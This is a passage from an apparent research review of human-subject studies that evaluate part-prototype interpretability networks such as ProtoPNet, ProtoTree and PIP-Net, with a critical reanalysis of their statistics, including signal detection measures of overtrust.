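A single patch can show whether a feature is recognisable, but not whether the prototype always represents that feature. A prototype whose best match is a clear picture of a head may respond just as strongly to wings. Davoodi's participants saw one patch per prototype, so they could not have noticed this.

*Personalized Interpretability* used a display that lets people see such mixtures. Its study was built on PIP-Net, a network whose classes can share prototypes and which shows each prototype as the ten image patches that activate it most. The 54 participants first decided whether the ten patches were inconsistent. If they were, participants sorted them into concept A, concept B and "something else". A program called YoursProtoP then copied the prototype and trained the two copies to respond to different concepts. Afterwards, participants said whether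 the new prototypes were more consistent than the old one.

| Images | Prototypes judged inconsistent | New prototypes judged more consistent | Agreement between participants on the sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

An algorithm picked the ten worst candidates for each set of images, so the first column shows how often people agreed with the algorithm and doesn't show that most of PIP-Net's prototypes are inconsistent. The improvement after splitting is encouraging but may be overstated, because participants were judging splits they had just made. A comparison with prototypes split at random would show how much of their approval came from having made the splits themselves.

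According to *Personalized Interpretability*, agreement on pets was probably low because these prototypes mixed more than two features, so two labels were not enough. The low agreement is also a useful result, because an average rating can hide disagreement about what a prototype shows. A prototype that half the people find obvious and half find baffling gets the same average as one that everyone finds mediocre.

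Participants can also judge a row of patches without splitting anything. Borycki and colleagues had people rate the visual coherence of such rows from 1 to 5, and participants in *DisParQ* rated consistency, also on a five-point scale.

Tasks with a checkable answer avoid the uncertainty about what a rating means. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people looked for the intruder among five images, four of which represented the same concept. Guessing succeeds one time in five, so the score has a clear baseline. Participants also named concepts in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern" if they saw none. Of all these tasks, naming comes closest to testing the first link, that a person can say which feature the patch shows. It takes more work to score because someone has to decide whether "neck" and "throat" are the same answer.

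### When a convincing patch misleads

Even if everyone gives a prototype the same name, the network may be responding to something else in the patch. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found a ProtoPNet prototype for the rusty blackbird that shows the bird's neck. In the test photographs that match it best, however, the most similar region is sometimes the neck and sometimes the beak or eyes. A participant who answers "neck" would describe the patch correctly but often be wrong about where the network will find a match.

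The way a prototype is displayed can also change which feature it appears to show. For the red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck, the usual rectangle marks the back of the head. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also applied Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which traces the similarity score back through the network to individual pixels, and it highlighted the beak. People might find either picture coherent, but their answers could not show which one better describes what the network uses.

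Davoodi and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are not rare. Participants accepted 90 percent of ProtoTree's prototypes, but in a separate experiment they accepted only 35 percent of its matches between a prototype and a region of a new image. Rymarczyk and colleagues list a similar uncertainty among ProtoPool's limitations. Even when a prototype is a real patch from a training image, it is unclear which of the patch's attributes it represents.

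A prototype that people find incoherent can still be a good explanation. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and other shapes. All the prototypes for one class showed background, yet the network was highly accurate. Participants would rightly say that these patches show no shape. But if the network really does use the background, the patches accurately show a problem with how it works, and an engineer would want to see them. A low coherence score can therefore reflect a fault in the classifier that the explanation correctly reveals. Conversely, a prototype that clearly shows water may look coherent and still be a poor reason for calling a bird a duck.

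Researchers can check part of this before recruiting anyone by changing one property of an image at a time and recomputing the similarity score. Suppose people describe a cardinal's prototype as a "red crest". If the score stays high when the crest is grey but drops sharply when its outline is blurred, the network is matching the crest's shape, and the description is wrong about the colour. Without such a check, a high coherence score shows that people agree about the picture, but they may still have misunderstood the prototype.

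## Asking people whether the prototype and the matched region look alike

A high similarity score from a part-prototype network means that the prototype and the matched region are close together in the network's feature space. Someone who reads the explanation will assume that they also look alike. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking people to rate the resemblance, accept or reject it, or find the matched region themselves.

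### Comparing people's ratings with the model's scores

In HIVE, Kim and colleagues showed each prototype beside its matched region and asked participants to rate the pair as not similar (1), somewhat not similar (2), somewhat similar (3) or similar (4). The scale has no midpoint, so participants had to form an opinion. The researchers tried precise similarity scores in early trials, but participants found them too hard.

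For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, which means the scores account for less than half a percent of the variation in the ratings. This is a poor result, especially since a path through the tree usually includes prototypes the model scored as absent as well as ones it scored as present. Participants therefore probably saw both good and bad matches, which should have made any agreement easier to detect.

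ProtoPNet's scores have no common scale across images, so Kim and colleagues compared rankings instead. The rank correlation was −0.25 in the distinction task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the agreement task (p = 0.12). The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong if ratings and scores were unrelated. Kim and colleagues concluded that the model's similarity scores differ from people's judgments of similarity. The negative correlations probably don't mean that people found the model's best matches the least similar, although that is how they read at face value.

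### What ten data points can show

The p-values are surprisingly high for studies of this size. In the agreement task, 50 people judged ten photographs with up to ten prototypes each, which makes up to 5,000 ratings. With anything like that many data points, a correlation of −0.52 would be significant beyond any doubt. The test must have used far fewer, and the usual formula shows how many:

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

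Here $r$ is the correlation, $n$ is the number of data points, and $t$ gives the p-value from a standard table. Only ten data points reproduce both published values:

| Data points | p-value for −0.25 | p-value for −0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

ProtoPNet also learns ten prototypes for each class, so each data point is probably the average rating of all the prototypes that the model gave the same rank, such as all those it ranked first. An early version of HIVE, from December 2021, supports this, because Kim and colleagues wrote there that they ordered the prototypes by participants' mean ratings and compared this order with the model's.

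The minus signs make sense if rank 1 means the most similar prototype, because high ratings would then go with low rank numbers and perfect agreement would give a correlation of −1. *Supplementary material for "HIVE"* does not explain the direction of the correlations in the caption to the plot of these results, but the accompanying text reports "no significant negative correlation", which suggests that a negative correlation would mean agreement. If this inference about the ranks is right, both results point weakly towards agreement between people and ProtoPNet.

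The ProtoPNet correlations are weak evidence at most, because with ten data points only a correlation beyond about 0.65 in either direction is statistically significant. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.76 to 0.45 for the distinction task and −0.87 to 0.16 for the agreement task. Both intervals include close agreement and no agreement at all, so the results neither establish nor rule out a gap between human and model similarity.

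It is also unclear whether participants in the agreement task saw the pairs in random order. Kim and colleagues report that they shuffled the prototypes, but in the early version, participants read on the agreement task's screen that the pairs run from high similarity to low, and on the distinction task's screen that the order is random. If participants in the agreement task saw a sorted list, some may have rated the first pairs higher because of their position. That could be why the correlation was stronger in this task, although with so few data points the difference may be chance.

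Even a perfect correlation between averages would reveal little about any single match. Suppose the average rating fell steadily from 2.7 for the model's first-ranked prototypes to 2.3 for its tenth-ranked ones. The correlation would be −1, but nobody looking at one explanation would notice a difference of 0.4 on a four-point scale. A better analysis would compute a separate rank correlation for each person and photograph, then average them. The agreement task would yield up to 500 such correlations, and their spread would show whether people agree with the model on some photographs and not on others. On a poster about HIVE, Kim and colleagues claimed only that the models' notion of similarity "sometimes" doesn't match that of humans, which is closer to what their data can support.

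Careless clicking would also weaken the correlations, but it can't be the only cause, because participants' ratings were consistent with their own decisions. In both ProtoPNet tasks, participants gave prototypes of the class they judged correct an average rating of 2.9. They gave prototypes of classes they judged incorrect an average of 2.0 in the agreement task and 2.1 in the distinction task. For ProtoTree, the averages in the agreement task were 2.4 and 2.0. All these differences were statistically significant.

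Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood the model's reasoning. Participants do seem to have grasped the rule of choosing the class whose prototypes look most like the photograph. But they judged similarity for themselves, so they would reliably reach the model's answer only if their judgments matched the model's. Some may also have chosen a class from the source photographs first and then rated its patches generously. Participants rated the matches and chose the class on the same screen, so we can't tell from the data which influenced the other. A researcher could find out by having one group rate the matches and another judge the predictions.

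On average, participants rated the resemblance between the prototype and the matched region slightly below "somewhat similar", even for the class they believed to be correct.

### Accepting or rejecting a match

Davoodi and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they asked directly whether a match was acceptable. Participants saw two matches at a time and chose the one whose two regions were "conceptually closer". The instructions gave a face matched to a cat's paws as an example of what not to choose. This standard is fairly lenient, since two bird heads of different colours could still count as conceptually close. The researchers also used only the prototypes that mattered most for classifying the image, so a model's less important matches may well look worse.

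Participants made 1,156 forced choices. In another 1,984 comparisons they could also answer "Both" or "None".

| Model | Forced choice | With "Both" and "None" |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 72% | 43% |
| ProtoPNet | 64% | 40% |
| ProtoTree | 52% | 35% |
| ProtoPool | 48% | 32% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 46% | 35% |
| SPARROW | 44% | 37% |
| ACE | 23% | 31% |

ACE's "matches" were simply two patches that it had assigned to the same concept.

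For every model, participants accepted fewer than half of the matches. They accepted 95 percent of TesNet's prototypes but only 43 percent of its matches.

The differences between the best models are too small to rank them reliably. If each model appeared equally often, participants judged about 567 matches per model, for a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The true margin is somewhat wider because each person judged several matches. TesNet and ProtoPNet are therefore statistically indistinguishable, but TesNet's lead over ProtoPool is probably real.

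A forced choice would have made TesNet's matches look much better. When participants had to choose between TesNet's matches and ACE's, they chose TesNet's 87 percent of the time. With the extra options and new images, participants accepted only 36 percent of TesNet's matches in this pairing and 26 percent of ACE's.

It is harder to say how bad 43 percent is, because the experiment has no benchmark for a good match. Researchers could easily create one with CUB's body-part labels by showing participants the same part of two birds of the same species, such as two cardinal beaks, and mixing these pairs with the model's matches. If people accepted 95 percent of these same-part pairs, 43 percent would be a serious failure. If they accepted only 60 percent, much of the problem would lie in the task, perhaps because small patches are hard to compare. Pairs of randomly chosen regions would provide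 the lower limit.

Davoodi and colleagues suggest that Deformable ProtoPNet and SPARROW did worse partly because their smaller patches leave less room around the edges for chance resemblances. If so, marking larger regions can raise a model's score, because two large patches are more likely to share some sky or plumage that has nothing to do with the match. Outlining regions of equal size for every model would remove this advantage, but the display would then follow each model's activation less closely.

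### Why a poor match can still produce the right class

Davoodi and colleagues attribute the low acceptance rates to how these networks learn. Training rewards a network for telling classes apart, but people reading the explanation expect the prototype and the matched region to look alike. The network classifies a photograph correctly if it matches the right class better than any other, even if that match is poor.

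ProtoPNet's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose there are seven classes with one prototype each, and the best region of a photograph has a squared distance of 4 from the right prototype and 5 from each of the other six. The similarity scores are

$$\log\frac{4+1}{4}\approx 0.22 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{5+1}{5}\approx 0.18$$

Both scores are very low compared with the 3.04 for the red breast in the tanager example, but the network still picks the right class. It can even give that class a high probability if its weights are large enough. With a weight of 100 for each prototype's own class and 0 for the others, the probability is about 91 percent.

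While preparing their experiments, Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet on seven classes of cats, dogs and their wild relatives, with only seven prototypes in total. It reached an accuracy of about 88 percent, although the prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched. The poor resemblance is unsurprising, since a single patch has to represent the fox in every photograph, whether it is facing the camera or curled up asleep.

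More prototypes should give the network a better chance of finding one that looks like the new image. Davoodi and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as the network starts to learn duplicates. Their results partly fit this account. People accepted fewer matches from ProtoPool than from ProtoPNet, which has about ten times as many prototypes for birds. But the two models differ in other ways too, so the number of prototypes may not be the reason.

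The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because ProtoPNet's training rewards closeness as well as separation. One part of its training objective pulls some region of each image towards a prototype, and another pushes images away from the prototypes of other classes. But the network measures closeness in features that it is learning at the same time, so it can learn features in which two patches are similar even if a person would never compare them. Hoffmann and colleagues had already shown in 2021, without participants, that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee visible resemblance.

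Davoodi and colleagues did not test their explanation with participants, but a simple test would be to train the same network with one, five and ten prototypes per class and ask people to accept or reject the matches. If the explanation is right, acceptance should rise with the number of prototypes even where accuracy hardly changes.

### Finding the region instead of rating it

*DisParQ* (October 2026) describes a test in which participants had to find the matched region. The DisParQ method learns prototypes from a pretrained image network without class labels and assigns each image location to exactly one prototype. The study compared it with PIP-Net and with CFM, which builds its concepts on a network trained with both images and text.

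Participants saw the patches that activate a prototype most strongly, then a new image with four lettered regions that the same model had identified. They chose the region they thought corresponded to the prototype, or "None of the above". The correct answer was always the region where the model had located the prototype. Someone guessing at random would score 25 percent if they chose among the four regions, or 20 percent if they chose among all five options.

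The 120 participants came from Clickworker, a platform for small paid tasks, and each answered seven of these questions per method. The images showed birds, cars, and a mixture of animals and objects from the PartImageNet collection.

| Method | All images | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69% | 65% | 73% | 69% |
| PIP-Net | 60% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| CFM | 52% | 50% | 57% | 49% |

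All three methods did much better than chance. DisParQ's lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with PIP-Net on birds, where the two scored almost the same.

DisParQ's 69 percent and TesNet's 43 percent come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that DisParQ's matches look more alike. Davoodi's participants saw the match and judged whether it was convincing. In the new task, people had to predict where the model would find the match, which they could do without being convinced by it. Suppose a prototype shows a bird's beak and the four regions are a wing, a tail, a foot and a blurred patch of head. A participant would probably choose the head by elimination, even if the patch looked nothing like the beak, but might well reject that match if asked to judge it.

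A participant can also see the resemblance and still answer incorrectly. If two of the regions show similar wheels, both resemble a wheel prototype, but only one counts as correct.

The score therefore depends on the three wrong regions as well as the right one. This may have favoured DisParQ. It assigns each location to a single prototype, so its regions can't overlap, while CFM's can. Four separate parts are easier to choose among than four regions that cover much of the same head. To compare the prototypes alone, a researcher could take the wrong regions from a fixed set of body parts and use the same ones for every method. But people who work with the model will see the model's own regions, so the original version may be more realistic.

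The task does have the great advantage of a checkable answer, and a comparison with the same study's consistency ratings shows why that is useful. Participants also rated how clearly all the patches of a prototype showed the same visual feature. Overall, they rated DisParQ's prototypes as significantly more consistent than those of both other methods. The results for the separate datasets often disagree with those of the region task:

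| Images | Consistency ratings | Finding the region |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | DisParQ ahead of both | DisParQ ahead of CFM, level with PIP-Net |
| Cars | DisParQ ahead of CFM only | DisParQ ahead of both |
| PartImageNet | All three similarly low | DisParQ ahead of both |

On birds, people found DisParQ's prototypes more consistent than PIP-Net's, but this did not help them find the matched region. On PartImageNet, they rated all three methods about equally low, yet found the right region far more often with DisParQ. This was the largest difference in the study, and it would have been missed if only ratings had been collected. Possibly, patches from very different objects look inconsistent even when they all show the same part, such as a head, but people can still use them to find that part in a new image.

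The significance tests in *DisParQ* treat the 120 participants as the sample, but the sample of prototypes is much smaller. The three versions of the survey each include seven prototypes per method, so each method is tested on only 21 prototypes, or seven per dataset. The tests show that other people would probably give similar answers about these prototypes, but other prototypes might produce a different result. If accuracy varies between prototypes with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average over 21 prototypes has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The difference between two methods then has a standard error of about 9 points, which is as large as DisParQ's lead over PIP-Net. The study used the same images for all three methods, which may reduce this uncertainty somewhat. Showing each participant a different random selection of prototypes would reduce it much more,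 without adding questions to the survey.

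## Asking people to predict the model's output

In an output prediction task, participants use the explanation to guess what the model predicted, whether or not that prediction was right. If the model calls a tanager a cardinal, the correct answer is "cardinal". The task therefore tests what participants understand about the model, whereas asking for the bird's actual species would test what they know about birds.

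Predicting the model's output and naming the true species have different answers only where the model makes mistakes. If the model is right on 80 percent of the photographs, a bird watcher who ignores the explanation and always names the true species will predict its output correctly on those 80 percent. Hiding the class names prevents this, and showing equal numbers of right and wrong predictions limits it.

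### Predicting the class from ten numbered matches

Davoodi and colleagues showed participants a numbered display of the ten strongest matches and their relative scores, with the class names hidden, and asked them to guess which class the model had chosen. The experiment used 607 of these displays. The last column of the table repeats the share of matches that participants accepted in the separate experiment on resemblance.

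| Model | Outputs predicted correctly | Matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96% | 40% |
| TesNet | 93% | 43% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 90% | 35% |
| SPARROW | 85% | 37% |
| ProtoPool | 49% | 32% |

If each model had about a fifth of the displays, ProtoPNet's lead over TesNet could be chance, but its lead over SPARROW probably isn't.

People predicted ProtoPNet's output almost every time, even though they rejected most of its matches. This is possible because people can work out the output from the class numbers. Suppose the ten matches for a photograph, from strongest to weakest, belong to classes 17, 52, 17, 17, 8, 17, 52, 17, 17 and 31. Class 17 has six of the ten matches, including the strongest, so the model almost certainly chose 17. The instructions told participants to look at the numbers, and the reward for beating chance made counting them a sensible strategy.

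A short computer program could probably do even better, because Davoodi and colleagues kept only images for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. If every prototype counted only towards its own class, and all had the same weight, the program could add up the relative scores for each class and pick the class with the largest total. It would be right every time without using any pictures, because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which total is largest. ProtoPNet's real weights differ slightly from this, so the program might make a few mistakes. Its score would still be a better benchmark for the 96 percent than random guessing, and a researcher can compute it before recruiting anyone.

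The high scores therefore show that people can do the last step that four of these networks perform, adding up matches to get a class, when the display gives them the matches and their class numbers. An explanation would be of little use if people couldn't do this. But the scores don't show that anyone compared the pictures. A researcher could test this by giving a second group the same displays with the pictures blanked out. If that group also scored 96 percent, the pictures would have contributed nothing to the scores.

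Borycki and colleagues used a task that left less room for this shortcut. Participants had to choose which explanation better matched a photograph, relying only on the explanations. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs.

The score of 49 percent for ProtoPool shows that the numbered display can still expose a real problem. ProtoPool's classes share prototypes, so each match came with three class numbers instead of one. For example, three matches might list classes 4, 17 and 52; 17, 30 and 52; and 17, 52 and 61. Classes 17 and 52 would be tied, and the display doesn't show which of them gets more weight from each prototype. A participant could narrow the answer to those two classes but would then have to guess. Davoodi and colleagues also blame the shared prototypes for the low score.

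In HIVE, Kim and colleagues asked participants to predict the model's output only for heatmaps, but their result for BagNet suggests how much the printed numbers help. BagNet's rule is as simple as adding up matches: it predicts the class whose heatmap contains the most evidence. Participants had to judge by eye which of four heatmaps that was. They identified the model's prediction 50.4 percent of the time when the model was right and 30.0 percent when it was wrong, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The explanations differ in other ways too, but a simple rule is evidently not enough when people have to estimate its inputs from a picture.

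### Following a tree and checking its steps

Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of the experiment because a list of ten scored matches doesn't fit a decision tree. They added that HIVE had already found the tree structure interpretable, but HIVE's results support only part of that claim.

Kim and colleagues first explained decision trees with a small example that classifies fruit, and asked participants whether its predictions were correct. They answered 86.5 percent of these questions correctly. In one version of the agreement task, participants then looked at ProtoTree's path for a bird photograph and marked the first step they disagreed with. Their accuracy was 52.8 percent, not significantly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing (p = 0.33). With 50 participants and the published spread of scores, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 47 to 58 percent, so the display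 can't have helped much.

Participants could follow a tree, then, but this did not enable them to check one. Following a tree means knowing which way to go after a "yes". Checking ProtoTree also means deciding whether "yes" was the right answer, for example whether a stored patch of wing really appears in the photograph. Small errors in these decisions add up quickly. Someone who judges each fork correctly nine times out of ten, independently of the others, will agree with all eight steps of a correct path with probability

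$$0.9^8\approx 0.43$$

This person understands trees perfectly but would still reject most correct paths. A participant could also accept an incorrect path, because a path can lead to the wrong species without any step looking wrong. If two species differ only in leg colour and no fork on the path checks the legs, the participant has nothing to object to.

A researcher can measure the two skills separately by using the same tree with two groups. One group is told whether each prototype is present and only has to find the class, while the other has to judge the prototypes as well. The difference between the groups' scores shows how much having to judge the prototypes lowers performance. Davoodi's numbered display resembles the first group's task, since participants are given the matches and their scores and aren't asked whether they are any good.

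### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020) warned in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that explanations can reveal the output people are supposed to predict. They ran two kinds of test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the model's output for a changed version of that input.

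Hase and Bansal's forward test keeps explanations from revealing the answers by explaining some examples and testing people on others. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. The first round provides a baseline, so any improvement should come from the explanations or from practice. The effect of practice could be measured with a group that repeats the test without explanations. Hase and Bansal also used equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions.

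Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 undergraduates to predict models' outputs on film reviews and census records, and collected 2,166 answers. They adapted one of the five explanation methods from ProtoPNet, but its prototypes were whole training examples, such as a review excerpt, rather than parts of examples.

| Test | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with prototypes | 95% confidence interval |
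|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 69.7% | −2.6 points | −12.2 to +7.0 |
| Counterfactual | 63.1% | +9.5 points | +1.0 to +18.1 |

People predicted about two thirds of the model's outputs with prototypes, but they did no worse in the first round, without them. A study without that baseline might have reported only the result with prototypes, which seems respectable on its own.

The improvement in the counterfactual test is encouraging but uncertain. Its p-value is 0.032, and it is the only significant result among ten, one for each method in each kind of test. If none of the methods worked and the ten results were independent, there would still be a 28 percent chance of at least one p-value that low. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them beside the input. The forward test also relied on memory, since participants couldn't look back at the 16 examples, and some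 said this was difficult.

Newer studies deal with the leak in different ways. *ConSim* (2025), which uses a language model in place of the human participant, also shows no explanation during the final test because it would reveal the label. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted how an AI would classify time series using heatmaps that covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of the region that mattered, depending on the participant's group. A prototype study could copy this design by replacing some of the model's matches with wrong ones, as a graded version of the random-prototype placebo.

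A counterfactual test would also suit part-prototype networks, because it makes counting useless. In the invented example from the beginning, the network calls a tanager a cardinal, with totals of 4.65 and 2.40. Now suppose someone edits the photograph so that the breast is grey, and the scores for the crest and the black wing stay the same. The best remaining match for the red-breast prototype is the tanager's head, and its score falls from 3.04 to 0.75. The total for cardinal drops to 2.36, just below the tanager's 2.40, and the network changes its answer. Someone who has only the original scores can't know which of them will fall, but someone who recognises the prototype as a red breast has a good chance of working it out. (A real test should use cases that are less close.)

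### Predicting decisions about text and driving

Two studies outside image classification had modest successes that are hard to interpret. In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a prototype network to detect propaganda in news sentences. Participants saw a sentence and five training examples, and predicted whether the model had classified the sentence as propaganda. They answered correctly 50 percent of the time when the examples came from the model's most influential prototypes, and 43.3 percent when they were random.

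Das and colleagues put the score for random guessing at 40 percent, because two of the five possible answers counted as correct for any sentence. But the fifth answer was "I have no idea", and someone who guessed at random among the other four would score 50 percent, the same as the people who saw the prototypes' examples.

Participants chose "I have no idea" 23.3 percent of the time with random examples and 8 percent with the model's examples. Those who made a prediction were right about 56 percent of the time with random examples and 54 percent with the model's. The model's examples apparently made people more willing to answer, but not more accurate. The samples seem to have been small, since the published percentages fit groups of 60 answers. *Proto-lm* (2023) reports that prototypes helped people reproduce a text model's outputs better than a random baseline did.

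The most useful result in the propaganda study is that participants correctly predicted the model's output 57 percent of the time when the model was right, but 43 percent when it was wrong. They may have decided for themselves whether the sentence was propaganda and assumed that the model would agree. This strategy works only when the model is right, so researchers should always report the two scores separately.

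Predicting a driving system's output includes predicting when it will fail. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, built PW-Net, which makes a trained agent choose its actions by comparing situations with prototypes that people have selected. They report that users trusted the agent more appropriately and performed better with PW-Net than with standard explanations or none. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that selects the prototypes automatically, and reports a study with two groups of 25 people that tested whether they could anticipate when a simulated racing car would fail.

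Each participant rated 20 scenes on a five-point scale for whether the car would drive safely. Ten scenes came from the car's usual environment, and it handled all of them. The other ten had new road types and red obstacles, and it failed in all of them. The groups with and without prototypes gave similar ratings for the familiar scenes. For the unfamiliar ones, the group without prototypes tended to overestimate safety, while the other group's ratings were more accurate. The paper describes this difference in words and plots, without a significance test.

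Because the car failed in every unfamiliar scene, participants could do well by rating anything unusual as unsafe. Prototypes would help with that simply by showing what normal driving looks like. This could be useful to a passenger, but it doesn't require understanding how the car chooses its actions. Randomly chosen frames from the usual track might have worked just as well. A stricter test would show the comparison group those random frames, and would include unusual scenes that the car handles safely and normal-looking ones in which it fails.

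CW-Net describes a self-driving car's reasoning in terms of concepts instead of prototypes. MIT News reported in September 2026 that its explanations helped safety drivers on a private track predict the car's behaviour more accurately. A larger simulation with non-experts gave similar results.

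## Asking people whether a single prediction is correct

An image classifier's user usually sees one prediction and has to decide whether to believe it. The agreement task tests this decision. In HIVE's version, Kim and colleagues showed participants five correct and five incorrect predictions in random order. Participants rated each one on a four-point scale, from fairly confident that it is correct to fairly confident that it is incorrect.

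If both "correct" answers count as acceptance, participants accepted 73.2 percent of ProtoPNet's right predictions and 53.6 percent of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, they accepted 66.0 and 62.8 percent. These results are the main evidence that prototypes lead to overtrust.

The evidence that people accept wrong predictions more than half the time is stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet. With 50 participants and the published spread of scores, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of wrong predictions accepted is 53 to 73 percent for ProtoTree but 43 to 64 percent for ProtoPNet, so people may have accepted ProtoPNet's wrong predictions no more than half the time. Participants also rated their confidence on a scale from 1 (fairly confident that the prediction is incorrect) to 4 (fairly confident that it is correct). ProtoPNet's right predictions averaged 3.0 and its wrong ones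 2.4, slightly below the midpoint of 2.5, because participants accepted a small majority of the wrong predictions but were more confident when they rejected one.

### Separating judgement from a lean towards "correct"

People may accept many wrong predictions either because they can't tell good matches from bad ones or because they say "correct" whenever they are in doubt. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures these two causes separately.

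It assumes that each explanation leaves the participant with an impression of how convincing it is, which we can picture as a point on a line. The impressions from wrong predictions form a bell curve. Those from right predictions form a second curve of the same width, further along the line. The participant accepts a prediction if the impression is above some threshold. Write $H$ for the share of right predictions accepted (the hit rate) and $F$ for the share of wrong predictions accepted (the false-alarm rate). Then

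$$d'=z(H)-z(F) \qquad\text{and}\qquad c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. The distance between the two curves, $d'$, measures how well people tell right predictions from wrong ones, and is 0 if they can't tell them apart. The threshold, $c$, is 0 if it lies midway between the curves and negative if people lean towards answering "correct".

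For ProtoPNet, $z(0.732)\approx 0.62$ and $z(0.536)\approx 0.09$, so $d'$ is about 0.53 and $c$ about −0.35. For ProtoTree, $d'$ is about 0.09 and $c$ about −0.37. Participants leaned toward judging predictions correct almost equally for both models, but they could tell ProtoPNet's right predictions from its wrong ones to some extent and ProtoTree's hardly at all. These values imply that participants shown one right and one wrong prediction side by side would pick the right one about 65 percent of the time with ProtoPNet and 52 percent with ProtoTree.

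Participants accepted wrong predictions mostly because they had trouble telling them from right ones. With the same $d'$ but no lean toward accepting predictions, they would still have accepted about 40 percent of ProtoPNet's errors, so the lean added only about 14 percentage points. The lean also barely reduced their average accuracy over right and wrong predictions in this test, which was 59.8 percent and would have been about 60.4 percent without it.

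ProtoPNet's 59.8 percent is significantly better than guessing, even under the least favourable assumption about how the two scores are correlated, but ProtoTree's result is not. Kim and colleagues give ProtoTree's overall accuracy as 53.6 percent (p = 0.10), although the two figures in their table average 51.6 percent.

The values of $d'$ and $c$ are approximate because they come from averages over participants who may have had very different thresholds. For example, if two people each have a $d'$ of 1, one might accept 98 percent of right predictions and 84 percent of wrong ones, while the other, who is far more sceptical, accepts 31 percent of right predictions and 7 percent of wrong ones. Their average rates are 64 and 45 percent, which give a $d'$ of only 0.48. HIVE's participants probably differed in this way. For ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, the standard deviation between participants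 was 35.9 points, whereas chance alone would produce about 22 points if each participant saw five photographs. A typical participant may therefore have been better at telling right predictions from wrong ones than the $d'$ of 0.53 suggests.

Calculating $d'$ separately for each person doesn't work well with so few photographs, because anyone who accepts all five correct predictions has a hit rate of 1, for which $z$ is infinite. It is better to fit one statistical model to everyone's individual answers, with a separate threshold for each participant and an adjustment for how difficult each photograph is. The four-point answers also help, because they provide three thresholds per person instead of one.

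### Whether the explanation causes the lean

HIVE had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations made people too trusting, which is what "overtrust" suggests in its everyday sense. People may have leaned toward judging predictions correct only because they expected computers to be right most of the time, as both models were on ordinary test photographs.

Participants' beliefs about the model's accuracy therefore matter, but they had little information to base them on. Kim and colleagues describe showing them one right and one wrong prediction before the task. According to *Supplementary material for "HIVE"*, questions about accuracy came at the end of the study, after participants had learned their own scores. Some may have taken the two examples to mean that half of the predictions would be wrong, while others may have assumed that errors would be rare.

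Even a slight expectation that the model is usually right would be enough to explain the lean. If $\pi$ is the share of predictions that someone expects to be right, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

$$c^*=\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

With ProtoPNet's $d'$ of 0.53 and an expected accuracy of 80 percent, the best threshold is about −2.6. Someone using it would accept about 99 percent of the wrong predictions, because the explanation provides too little evidence to outweigh their expectation that the model is right. The observed threshold of −0.35 is best for someone who expects about 55 percent of the predictions to be right. Real participants don't calculate thresholds, but such a small bias toward accepting predictions doesn't require a special cause.

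People also lean towards "correct" when they have no explanation. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) gave 60 people a similar task with CUB photographs and no explanations. They saw the predicted species, the model's confidence and six photographs of that species. They accepted 89.9 percent of right predictions and 58.8 percent of wrong ones, a larger share of errors than HIVE's participants accepted with ProtoPNet's prototypes. Their $c$ was about −0.75. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, particularly because the confidence scores may have encouraged people to accept. But people can clearly accept more than half of the errors without seeing an explanation.

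Kim and colleagues attribute their result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one has already been told. The display makes this plausible. Participants learn the model's answer first, then see up to ten prototypes, all from the predicted species. This probably encourages them to look for resemblances, and with ten pairs of bird parts they will usually find a few. The display doesn't show how well another species would have matched. Kim and colleagues also found that participants leaned towards answering "correct" with both kinds of heatmap, which fits confirmation bias but would also fit a general expectation that the model is accurate.

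The best evidence that explanations can make errors more convincing comes from a study of handwritten digits. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) randomly assigned 349 people to see a classifier's answers with either an explanation, which was three similar digits from the training data, or a kind of placebo, which was three unrelated digits with their labels. Participants rated how correct each answer was from 1 to 5. Wrong answers received an average rating of 1.82 with explanations and 1.62 without in the first experiment, and 1.40 and 1.24 in the second. Ratings of right answers hardly differed.

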